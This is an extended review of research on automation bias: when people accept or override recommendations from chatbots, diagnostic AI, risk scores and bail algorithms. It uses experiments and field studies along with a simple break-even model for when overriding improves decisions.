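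Finally, people may accept a recommendation to avoid responsibility for the decision. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for patient safety professionals, repeats a suggestion that users who hand tasks to an automated system also hand over responsibility for them, and so become less vigilant. Fear of blame could also lead a vigilant caseworker to close a file against her own judgment, because the program's low-risk rating is easier to defend than a hunch.

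These explanations make different predictions about what would change the caseworker's decision:

| Explanation | Why she accepts the 4 | What might change her decision |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic response | Agreeing takes the least effort | A reason to check the score |
| Competing demands | Other files need her attention | Fewer files |
| Anchoring | The 4 affects how she reads the file | Reading the file before she sees the score |
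| Rational deference | The program is usually right | Evidence that it is wrong about cases like this one |
| Avoiding responsibility | She fears blame if she overrides it | Protection from blame |

More than one of these explanations may apply to the same decision. A busy caseworker could have good reasons to trust the program and also be glad to skip reading the file.

### Is AI a third system?

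Shaw and Nave (2026) argue in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that dual-process theory is incomplete because it assumes that all thinking happens inside a person's head. Their Tri-System Theory adds AI as "System 3", which is external and automated. It is also data-driven, so its answers depend on its training data, including any gaps and biases, and dynamic, so it responds to the user as they go along.

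According to the theory, System 3 can supply an answer before a person forms her own intuition, or make deliberation seem unnecessary. It can also prompt deliberation by contradicting her expectations.

Shaw and Nave distinguish two ways of using a chatbot. In *cognitive offloading*, a person delegates part of a task but goes on reasoning. For example, a caseworker might ask a chatbot to summarise an 80-page file and then judge the risk herself. In *cognitive surrender*, she asks the chatbot whether to send a visitor and adopts its answer as her own without checking it. In their experiments, people often adopted a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem.

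Shaw and Nave say that surrender differs from automation bias because automation bias concerns specific errors of omission and commission, whereas surrender is a broader disposition to depend on the system. People can surrender even when the system is right. But automation bias in Mosier and Skitka's sense can also occur when the aid is right, because people may stop looking for information either way. Errors just make this easier for researchers to see.

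The theory does add an account of how people can come to regard an AI system's reasoning as their own. The older work on cockpit aids had less reason to consider this, because a pilot who obeys a fire warning knows that it came from the display. Someone who reads a chatbot's fluent argument for closing a file may later remember the argument as her own, and feel more confident than a bare score would have made her.

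It is less clear that AI should count as a third system in the same sense as the other two. Type 1 and Type 2 processing are ways a person handles information, while a chatbot's answer is information she receives. Accepting it is a further step, which she can take with or without much thought. Shaw and Nave's outline of surrender includes some brief System 1 processing. An experienced colleague is also an outside source that can answer a person's questions, yet psychologists haven't needed another system to explain why people listen to colleagues. AI may be easier to depend on than a colleague because it is always available and answers almost anything, but this is a difference of degree.

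Surrender is also hard to tell apart from rational deference. Shaw and Nave expect people who surrender to rarely override the system, justify their answers briefly and feel too confident even when they are wrong. Someone with good reason to trust a system would also rarely override it, might have little to add to its answer, and would be overconfident when it misled them. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender can be sensible, or even optimal, when the system is statistically better than the person. To identify uncritical surrender, researchers would need to know whether a person would have responded to a good reason for doubt.

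### Recommending jokes under pressure

If accepting a recommendation is a heuristic response, people should do it more when they are short of time, just as belief influences their reasoning more under a deadline. In *Algorithm Reliance*, a study of service work, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) ran an experiment that bears on this prediction. Despite its subtitle, *Fast and Slow*, the paper cites none of the main dual-process theorists.

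The University of Michigan news article *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* reports that the study had roughly 400 participants. They recommended jokes to simulated customers. Snyder and colleagues showed them how each customer had rated four jokes, on a scale from −10 to 10, and asked them to choose one of eight others. Participants worked for five rounds of five minutes. They earned more if the customer liked the joke and if the customer received it quickly, counting time in the queue.

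Some participants had no algorithm, while others had a superior or an inferior one that predicted which joke the customer would like best. Those with an algorithm had to click a button to see its choice, and the click also selected that joke for them to submit. Accepting the recommendation therefore took very little effort.

The researchers also varied how busy participants were. In the busy condition, a customer arrived every 8 seconds on average, or about 37 or 38 per round. A participant who spent 20 seconds on each customer could serve only 15 of them, leaving more than 20 in the queue.

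Participants were more willing to use the algorithm when they were busy. Dual-process theory predicts this, but so does rational deference, because stopping to think has a greater downside when customers are waiting. Participants were also more willing to use the superior algorithm than the inferior one, so they weren't just accepting whatever appeared. Compared with participants who had no algorithm, those with the superior one recommended better jokes, and those with the inferior one recommended slightly worse jokes.

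The time participants took is more revealing, and indicates that accepting a recommendation can be slow and deliberate. If accepting were always a quick default, having an algorithm should have made people faster. It did so only for busy participants with the superior algorithm, although everybody would have earned more by working faster. Snyder and colleagues conclude that any gain in speed depends partly on how long people deliberate about using the advice.

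Accepting a recommendation can also become quicker with experience. The busy participants with the superior algorithm worked especially fast in the later rounds, as they increasingly defaulted to its advice. For these participants, who had the most reason to accept, accepting seems to have become more like a heuristic response over 25 minutes.

This makes the effect of time pressure harder to interpret. *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2022), an earlier working paper on the same kind of task, reported that the effect of a busy queue grew over time because serving more customers gave participants more experience with the algorithm. Being busy may therefore have taught people to trust the algorithm as well as leaving them less time to think. Researchers could separate the two effects by letting everyone practise on the same number of customers before making some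 of them hurry.

The working paper also reported that participants generally relied very little on the algorithm, though relying on it improved their performance. Telling them about its benefits made them rely on it more. If they had only wanted to avoid effort, they would have used it without this encouragement.

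## What do people do when the recommendation is wrong?

Puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem have definite answers, so researchers can deliberately give people wrong advice and count how often they reject it. This is harder with joke recommendations, because a joke isn't clearly good or bad until a customer hears it.

Shaw and Nave tested this in three experiments, which they published as a preprint in January 2026 along with their theory of AI as a third system of thought. They used seven reworded puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, next to each question. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. On a bat-and-ball problem, for example, it would either explain why the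 ball costs 5 cents, the correct answer, or confidently explain why it costs 10.

The first study tested 359 people in a university laboratory. The 121 who had no chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The others solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

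Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence to 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to face more of its wrong answers were not reliably less confident. Shaw told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that AI "carries few markers of doubt". If so, a person who felt slightly unsure of "10 cents" could easily lose that useful doubt after reading a fluent argument for it.

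### How often did the chatbot mislead people?

When the chatbot was wrong, four out of five people who asked for its answer agreed with it, but many of them would have made the same mistake without it. The chatbot's wrong answers were always the ones that people tend to think of anyway, and people with no chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many. Suppose that the chatbot made no difference on questions where people didn't consult it. When it was wrong, accuracy over all questions fell by 45.8 − 31.5 = 14.3 percentage points, and people consulted it on 52.8% of those questions. The fall on the questions where they did consult it would then be

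$$\frac{14.3}{0.528} \approx 27$$

percentage points. So out of every 100 times that people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer about 80 times, but it cost them a correct answer only about 27 times. In most of the other 53 cases, they would probably have gone wrong by themselves.

The design therefore can't separate overriding the chatbot from overriding one's own first answer. One participant might think of "10 cents", feel unsure, and ask the chatbot, which agrees with her. Another might work out "5 cents" and then abandon it because the chatbot disagrees. Both answer "10 cents", and Shaw and Nave count both as cognitive surrender. But the first participant did act on her doubt, by asking for a second opinion that turned out to be wrong.

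If a chatbot sometimes gave an untempting wrong answer, such as 25 cents, researchers could tell the errors people took from the chatbot from those they would have made on their own. Few people think of 25 cents by themselves, so anyone who gave that answer would almost certainly have got it from the chatbot.

By the same calculation, the chatbot's right answers turned about 46 wrong answers in every 100 into correct ones, so people will often give up a tempting answer when they get a better one with an explanation. Meyer and Frederick's hint about $5 had failed with most people, but those people hadn't asked for it and it came without an explanation.

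### A time limit, then pay and feedback

If people accept a chatbot's answer because it saves effort, they should presumably do so more when they are in a hurry. In the second study, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each question. Everyone answered one question without the chatbot, and the time limit reduced accuracy on it to 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for participants without the limit.

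But people in a hurry didn't consult the chatbot more often or follow its wrong answers reliably more often. The busy participants in the joke experiment relied more on their algorithm, perhaps because they could accept its choice with one click. Shaw and Nave's participants had to consult the chatbot, read its reply and type an answer, which takes up much of 30 seconds.

The third study gave about half of its 450 participants a reason to be careful. This group earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. The table gives the percentage of the chatbot's answers that people rejected after consulting it.

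| | Rejected when wrong | Rejected when right |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 20.2% | 7.3% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% |

Someone who rejected answers at random would reject right ones as often as wrong ones, so the difference between the columns is more informative than either column alone. Without pay and feedback, the participants in the third study could barely tell the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones, and the difference of about 8 points could be due to chance. With pay and feedback it grew to 34.5 points. These people had become more selective, which is better than becoming more suspicious. (The odd result for the 30-second group, who rejected more right answers than wrong ones, may come from people who ran out of time before they could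 type anything.)

This is good evidence that many people who accept wrong advice could have done better. It is weaker evidence that pay and feedback protected people from the chatbot in particular, because they also helped people who were working alone:

| Study 3 | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

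People did 11.7 points worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot, and 18.7 points worse with pay and feedback. The increase could be due to chance, since each person answered only one question without the chatbot, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice. People seem to have got better at the puzzles in general, and some of that improvement carried over to questions where the chatbot was wrong.

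Pay and feedback also work in different ways, and Shaw and Nave always gave them together. Pay gives people a reason to make an effort. People learn from feedback that the chatbot makes mistakes, so someone who has just entered its answer and been told it was incorrect has good reason to check the next one, even if she cares little about 20 cents. Separating the two effects would require one group with pay alone and another with feedback alone.

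Shaw and Nave expected feedback to help distinguish surrender from ordinary trust. People who defer to the chatbot because they think it is accurate should stop once they see it fail, whereas people who have surrendered should continue. Many kept deferring. But each participant could consult the chatbot on only six questions. It was wrong on about three of them, and participants consulted it about half the time, so a typical participant would have seen only one or two wrong answers. That isn't much evidence against a chatbot she may have used successfully for years.

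### Who rejects a chatbot's wrong answer?

After the puzzles, participants filled in short questionnaires about their trust in AI and their need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thought. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence.

Trust had the most consistent effect. In the first study, people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong answers. If a person of average trust had an 80% chance of following a wrong answer, someone whose trust was one standard deviation higher would have had about a 93% chance. Trust also predicted following the chatbot in the second study. But people rated their trust after using the chatbot, so some may have reported trusting it because they had just relied on it.

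Fluid intelligence had a large effect in the opposite direction in the first study. An increase of one standard deviation would have lowered an 80% chance of following a wrong answer to about 48%. In the second study, fluid intelligence had no reliable effect on following the chatbot. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the second covers the chatbot's right answers as well as its wrong ones. More intelligent people should accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, and these tendencies could cancel out.

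In the first study, people who scored high on need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking, got more puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong. This seems to be partly because they consulted it less. Those who did consult it followed its wrong answers about as often as other people who consulted it. The second study found only a weak tendency for high scorers to consult the chatbot less, which could easily be due to chance.

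When Shaw and Nave pooled all three studies, people with higher fluid intelligence or a greater need for cognition were more likely to replace a wrong answer from the chatbot with a correct one of their own. However, the pooled data include the first study, so this result does not independently confirm that study's finding. A new experiment that measured these traits beforehand would be more convincing.

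In the second study, the 315 people who used the chatbot at least twice were much more accurate when it was right than when it was wrong, while the other 170 did about equally well either way. The heavier users trusted AI more and enjoyed thinking less, though they were no less intelligent. Shaw and Nave also show that the more people used the chatbot, the more closely their accuracy followed its accuracy. But people chose for themselves how much to use it, so heavy use may partly be a sign that someone would have deferred to it anyway.

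### Saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong, but not whether they would have preferred to give no answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) point out this gap and report five experiments, with 3,132 participants, designed to fill it.

The study's six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. People have rarely written about such details online, so the study's chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always made something up. Participants could leave any question blank or write "I don't know".

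In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat that used the chatbot's recorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. A later experiment also asked people how confident they felt. When the chatbot was available, average confidence rose from about 30 out of 100 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

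Marcoccia and colleagues then tried to make people more careful by paying 10 cents for a correct answer, deducting 10 cents for a wrong one and giving nothing for "I don't know". The table shows their second comparison of paying with not paying, in which people saw a reminder of the payments with every question. In the third, they removed the choice of whether to consult the chatbot.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot available |
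|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no pay | 32% | 2% |
| Declined to answer, pay | 41% | 8% |
| Correct, no pay | 28% | 11% |
| Correct, pay | 27% | 16% |

Under these payments, it makes sense to answer only if you are more likely to be right than wrong. The paid participants who had the chatbot were right on 16% of the questions and wrong on about 76%, so on average they lost

$$0.76 \times 10 - 0.16 \times 10 = 6$$

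cents per question, or 36 cents over the six. Those without the chatbot lost about 3 cents in total. A person who had left every line blank would have done better than either group.

With pay, people consulted the chatbot on 4.5 of six questions, down from 5.3. In the last experiment, the chatbot's answer appeared automatically, so people couldn't avoid it. Pay still raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, so some people must have rejected advice they had seen. Marcoccia and colleagues describe no feedback after each question, which suggests that pay can help without feedback, though their task differed from Shaw and Nave's.

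These experiments avoid one of the main problems with the puzzles. People trying to remember which animal was on a pirate ship's bow have no standard wrong intuition about it, so a wrong answer from the chatbot doesn't usually match one of their own. Since people with the chatbot gave fewer correct answers, it must have led some of them to abandon answers they would otherwise have got right. Anyone can also say "I don't know" or leave a line blank without special knowledge, whereas somebody who can't work out the price of the ball has nothing to put in place of "10 cents".

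Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the chatbot was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. The researchers had picked the questions to defeat the chatbot, and they report that several leading models often answered all but the hardest one correctly. Someone who has found chatbots good at film trivia could reasonably expect another good answer. It is harder to excuse them for feeling 76% sure of it, or for betting money on it when they had no memory of their own to compare it with. The researchers say nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

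*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) extends Shaw and Nave's idea to students who retained less of the mathematics they had studied with generative AI, and interprets the pattern as surrender across a population. That may be correct, but students could learn less by accepting right answers as well as wrong ones, so their results don't show how often people fail to override a mistake.

### Radiologists and a wrong suggestion

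People answering film questions for 30 pence have little at stake and no training, but trained professionals with more at stake also accept wrong recommendations. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulation by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

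*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and assigned them categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. Before choosing each category, they saw one that was presented as an AI system's suggestion but that the researchers had picked. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

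A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy unless the suggestion was wrong. Even then, the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years' experience according to Inside Precision Medicine, got more than half of the cases wrong. A hospital that checked only cases where the suggestion was right might therefore think its newest radiologists were as good as its most senior ones.

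The radiologists didn't accept every suggestion, since all three groups got about a fifth of the cases wrong when the suggestion was right. How much the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy is harder to judge, because the figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, and part of the gap comes from the help that right suggestions gave. Having the radiologists read the same mammograms without suggestions would show how well they did alone. The error rate of 12 in 40 was also artificial, and readers who had just seen ten correct suggestions had reason to trust the next one.

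*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller test in which nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and was 19 both times for very experienced readers.

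Both studies suggest that experience protects radiologists, though with so few readers the complete protection in the second could be luck. Experience may not protect people in other jobs. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than others to miss problems that their automated aids failed to report.

An experienced radiologist may resist a wrong recommendation because she sees more in the image, in which case her advantage is mindware, or because she is more willing to trust her own judgment over the machine's. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that the inexperienced readers in Dratsch's study were less confident in their own ratings, which fits either explanation.

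### Screeners who could see the records

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied call workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect their agency should investigate. A program gives them a risk score for each call. For a time, it miscalculated some of the information about families' past contact with child welfare, so some of the scores it showed were wrong. This unplanned error let the researchers see how people treat wrong advice about real children.

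The call workers overrode wrong scores more often than correct ones. The program had a mistaken version of a family's history, but the call workers, unlike people doing the laboratory tasks, could look up the correct history in the data system. They also knew what the caller had alleged. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, they used their experience and outside information to send on some calls despite low scores.

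A radiologist who doubts an AI system's suggestion has only her own reading of the image, which the system has supposedly read too. Someone solving a bat-and-ball problem has all the information she needs, but she has to do the sum. Most people faced with the film questions had only a vague memory. A call worker could find the program's mistake by reading. If the score was low and the file showed three earlier investigations, she could see the conflict on her screen and didn't need to produce the competing answer herself.

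This is the most encouraging of these studies, but call workers could have produced the same result without noticing any mistakes. A worker who never looks at the score and makes the correct decision on 70% of calls will agree with 70% of the correct recommendations and disagree with 70% of the wrong ones. She will be recorded as overriding wrong recommendations more than twice as often as correct ones, even though she didn't know what any of them were.

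De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the call workers neither shunned the program entirely nor always deferred to it, so they can't all have been like her. They probably gave the score some weight, but less than they gave to what they had heard and read. That may be a good way to work, but it isn't the same as detecting an error, and it would protect families less if the call workers' own information were wrong too.

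De-Arteaga and colleagues also caution that the same people might behave differently with hypothetical calls in a laboratory, where much less would depend on their decisions. Their results may therefore differ from the others partly because of the stakes and partly because of the information, and a study of one agency can't separate the two.

### Which requirement was missing?

An override needs detection, mindware, inhibition and a disposition to make the effort. None of these studies was designed to measure all four, and most vary something that could affect several at once.

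| Study | What it helps to isolate | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, optional chatbot | The effect of wrong advice on accuracy | All four, because the advice matches the tempting answer |
| Shaw and Nave, 30 seconds | The effect of having less time | Time to detect, to calculate and to inhibit |
| Shaw and Nave, pay and feedback | Errors that people could have avoided | Disposition (pay) and detection (feedback) |
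| Marcoccia and colleagues | Disposition, through pay; declining needs no mindware | Failure to detect, and reasonable trust |
| Dratsch and colleagues | The effect of experience | Mindware, and confidence in one's own judgment |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | None of the four | Detecting a wrong score, and giving it little weight |

Across the three puzzle experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time and replaced its answer with the correct one 19.7% of the time. In the remaining 7.1% of cases, they rejected its answer but gave another wrong one. With the 30-second limit, this share rose to 13.8%. These people overrode the chatbot but lacked the knowledge ("mindware"), capacity or time to find the correct answer. The share of people who couldn't have solved the puzzle is surely higher, because most of them would have had no reason to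 reject the chatbot's answer.

It is harder to tell whether people notice that a recommendation is wrong. In the third puzzle experiment, people rated their confidence after every question, and they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. De Neys found that people tend to feel slightly less sure of their own wrong answers, so a similar dip here would have suggested that they noticed a problem. The lack of a dip suggests that they may not have, but the averages include questions on which people never consulted the chatbot, which could hide a small effect.

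Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the *weak* form, a person follows a recommendation without looking at the available evidence against it. A radiologist who barely glances at the image before accepting a suggestion, for example, has failed to detect a conflict. In the *strong* form, the person looks at the evidence and follows the recommendation anyway. A radiologist who sees that the image looks normal, but accepts a suggestion that it doesn't, has detected the conflict and resolved it in favour of the recommendation.

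These two radiologists can't be told apart by their final ratings, but records of where they looked might show the difference. The RSNA (2023) announcement of Dratsch's study mentions plans to use eye-tracking to do this. Researchers can also ask radiologists for their reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they changed a rating after seeing an AI system's output. In some cases the system had pointed out something they had overlooked, and in about as many they simply trusted it more than their first judgment. When they changed only their confidence, trust was the main reason.

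The strong form doesn't fit easily into Stanovich's list of requirements. The radiologist who sees a normal image but defers to the machine has noticed the conflict, has a better answer ready and may easily keep it in mind. She gives it up because she thinks the machine is more likely to be right. She can't check her answer the way people can check "5 cents", so she also has to judge whose opinion deserves more weight, and in many hospitals the machine's opinion might deserve more.

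## When does overriding a recommendation improve the decision?

A radiologist who accepts a system's recommendation over her own reading may be making a mistake or avoiding one. Nobody can always tell right recommendations from wrong ones, so if she sometimes overrides the system, she will correct some of its mistakes and replace some of its right answers with wrong ones. Overriding improves her decisions overall only if she corrects more errors than she introduces.

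### The break-even point

Suppose a system is right with probability *p*, and a person overrides its wrong recommendations at rate *h* and its right ones at rate *f*. If each case has only one correct answer, overriding a right recommendation always produces a wrong answer, while overriding a wrong one produces the correct answer with probability *c*.

If she accepted everything, she would be right with probability *p*. By overriding, she gains (1 − *p*)*hc* and loses *pf*, so overriding beats always accepting only if

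$$(1-p)hc > pf, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p < \frac{hc}{hc + f}.$$

The fraction on the right is her break-even point. If the system is right more often than that, she would do better to accept every recommendation.

The third puzzle experiment by Shaw and Nave supplies some real values for *h* and *f*. Without pay and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.0% of its wrong answers and 12.4% of its right ones. The most favourable assumption is that everyone who rejected a wrong answer found the correct one, so that *c* = 1. Their break-even point is then

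$$\frac{0.200}{0.200 + 0.124} \approx 0.62.$$

With pay and feedback, people rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers and 7.8% of the right ones, which raises the break-even point to

$$\frac{0.423}{0.423 + 0.078} \approx 0.84.$$

These figures are slightly too high, because across all three puzzle experiments, people who rejected a wrong answer replaced it with the correct one only about 74% of the time. Using that value for *c* lowers the two break-even points to about 0.54 and 0.80.

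The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, so overriding it was worthwhile for both groups. Out of 100 answers, the group with pay and feedback would have rejected about 21 wrong ones and 4 right ones. If the same people had used a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would have rejected about 4 wrong answers and 7 right ones, and overriding would have made their decisions worse overall.

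People with the 30-second limit in the second experiment had a break-even point of 0.46, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation, even from a chatbot that was right half the time. Some of them may simply have run out of time, though.

### More accurate systems

The condition can also be written as

$$\frac{hc}{f} > \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which shows how selective a person has to be. With *c* = 1, she must override wrong recommendations at least this many times as often as right ones:

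| How often the system is right | How many times as often |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

Shaw and Nave's participants had a ratio of 1.6 without pay and feedback, and 5.4 with them. The ratio needed for overriding to help rises steeply as the system becomes more accurate, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. If the group with pay and feedback used a system that was right 99% of the time, they would correct about 4 mistakes and change about 77 right answers to wrong ones in every 1,000 recommendations.

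As in the dustmen problem, a recommendation that looks wrong may still be more likely right than wrong, because right recommendations are so much more common.

People may also become worse at spotting mistakes as mistakes become rarer, because they get less practice. The remaining errors may be harder to see if the developers have already fixed the obvious ones. Both effects would lower *h*. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time, so their results are a poor guide to how people treat a system that is wrong once in fifty.

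However, a fall in *h* doesn't necessarily lower the break-even point. If a person becomes half as likely to override both right and wrong recommendations, the ratio stays the same, and her overrides do less good and less harm. The break-even point falls when she loses her ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, for example because she stops reading the files but still rejects an occasional score she dislikes.

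### When one mistake is worse than the other

Some mistakes in child protection do more harm than others, although the discussion so far has counted them all equally. If the caseworker accepts a wrong recommendation to close a file, a child who needs help doesn't get a visit. That is worse than the afternoon somebody loses to an unnecessary visit when she overrides a correct recommendation.

Suppose that the first mistake is *L* times as bad as the second. There are only two options, so *c* = 1, and overriding reduces the total harm if

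$$p < \frac{hL}{hL + f}.$$

For the less selective of the two groups (*h* = 0.200, *f* = 0.124), setting *L* to 20 raises the break-even point from 0.62 to 0.97. When the recommendation is to send a visitor, the costs are reversed, so *L* is 1/20 and the break-even point drops to about 0.07. A caseworker who is only slightly better than chance at spotting mistakes should therefore feel fairly free to override low scores but should hardly ever override high ones.

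However, the program's designers may have already allowed for the fact that missing a child who needs help is worse than a wasted visit. If they set it to recommend a visit whenever the chance that a child needs help is above 5%, they have in effect treated a missed child as 19 times as bad as a wasted visit. A caseworker who then adds the same caution counts the harm of missing a child twice.

A decision may also have different consequences for the person making it than for everybody else. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's interpretation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less harmful to the judge, who can share the blame. If so, some judges had been too cautious because they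 feared blame, or became too lenient because they feared it less, and the increase alone doesn't show which.

### Hiring managers

Puzzles have known answers, but to find out whether overrides help at work, researchers need to measure how the decisions turned out.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) judged hiring decisions by how long new employees stayed. They studied 15 firms that hired people for one kind of low-skilled service job and had introduced an online test that rated applicants green (the most promising), yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the colours but let them hire whom they liked.

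In this study, a manager makes an *exception* by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one goes unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made, given who had applied and how many people they needed. Some managers made many more than others.

Managers who made more exceptions to the hiring recommendations ended up with worse employees. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for 6 to 7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they had learned something useful in an interview, those who made more of them should have ended up with better employees. Short stays matter to these firms because half of the employees who left had done so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

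Hoffman and colleagues could see who was hired but not who had received an offer, so some apparent overrides may be cases where a manager hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down. When they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely to have happened, they found the same pattern.

They also compared people hired as exceptions with better-scoring applicants whom the manager first passed over but hired in a later month. Greens passed over for reds stayed about 14% longer than those reds, and yellows passed over for reds stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed only 4% longer than those yellows, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence against hiring reds ahead of better-scoring applicants is therefore stronger than the evidence against hiring yellows ahead of greens.

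At the six firms that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions didn't hire more productive people, so they don't seem to have been giving up loyalty in exchange for speed. An experiment that gave some managers discretion and denied it to others would be stronger evidence, but these findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that managers mostly overrode the test because they knew better.

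### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases in a large city on the American east coast. A program scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

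The quality of these overrides is hard to measure, partly because a lenient judge releases more people, so more of them will commit misconduct even if she ranks defendants perfectly by risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

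The other difficulty is that nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a score below a given level. Their cases therefore show roughly how all defendants with such scores would have behaved. The researchers extrapolated from these cases to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone.

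On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. Ninety per cent did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it.

The skilled judges overrode about as often as the less skilled ones, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They differed in how they weighed information that the algorithm didn't use. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address, which predicts little. In a survey, they also put far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant had money. The skilled judges were no more experienced, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

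A judge might also override the algorithm because she cares about something other than misconduct. The law in this city doesn't allow that, and the results were similar when the researchers looked at particular kinds of misconduct or defendant, but they can't rule it out completely. They estimated that about a tenth of judges beat the algorithm. But their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify which ones, so a court that wanted to let only its best judges override would have trouble picking them.

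Closer scrutiny doesn't seem to turn poor overrides into good ones. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), judges facing re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain, and went back to normal shortly afterwards, but the rate of misconduct hardly changed.

Angelova and colleagues mention medical examples on both sides. Abaluck and others found that most departures from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat were not justified by any measurable difference in how much the patients stood to benefit. Finkelstein and others found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Guidelines are not predictions about a particular patient, but deciding when to depart from them is much the same problem.

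### Formulas and broken legs

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a short book comparing *clinical* prediction, in which an expert weighs up a case in her head, with *statistical* prediction, in which a formula combines the facts. The formulas did at least as well in nearly every comparison he could find. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, written after a meta-analysis had collected 136 such studies. No more than 5% of them favoured the clinicians, though many of the rest were close to ties.

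Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even a formula with crude weights, such as one that counts every factor equally, tends to predict better than an expert's intuition when both have the same numbers. One reason is that a formula gives the same answer every time it is applied to the same case, while people often don't.

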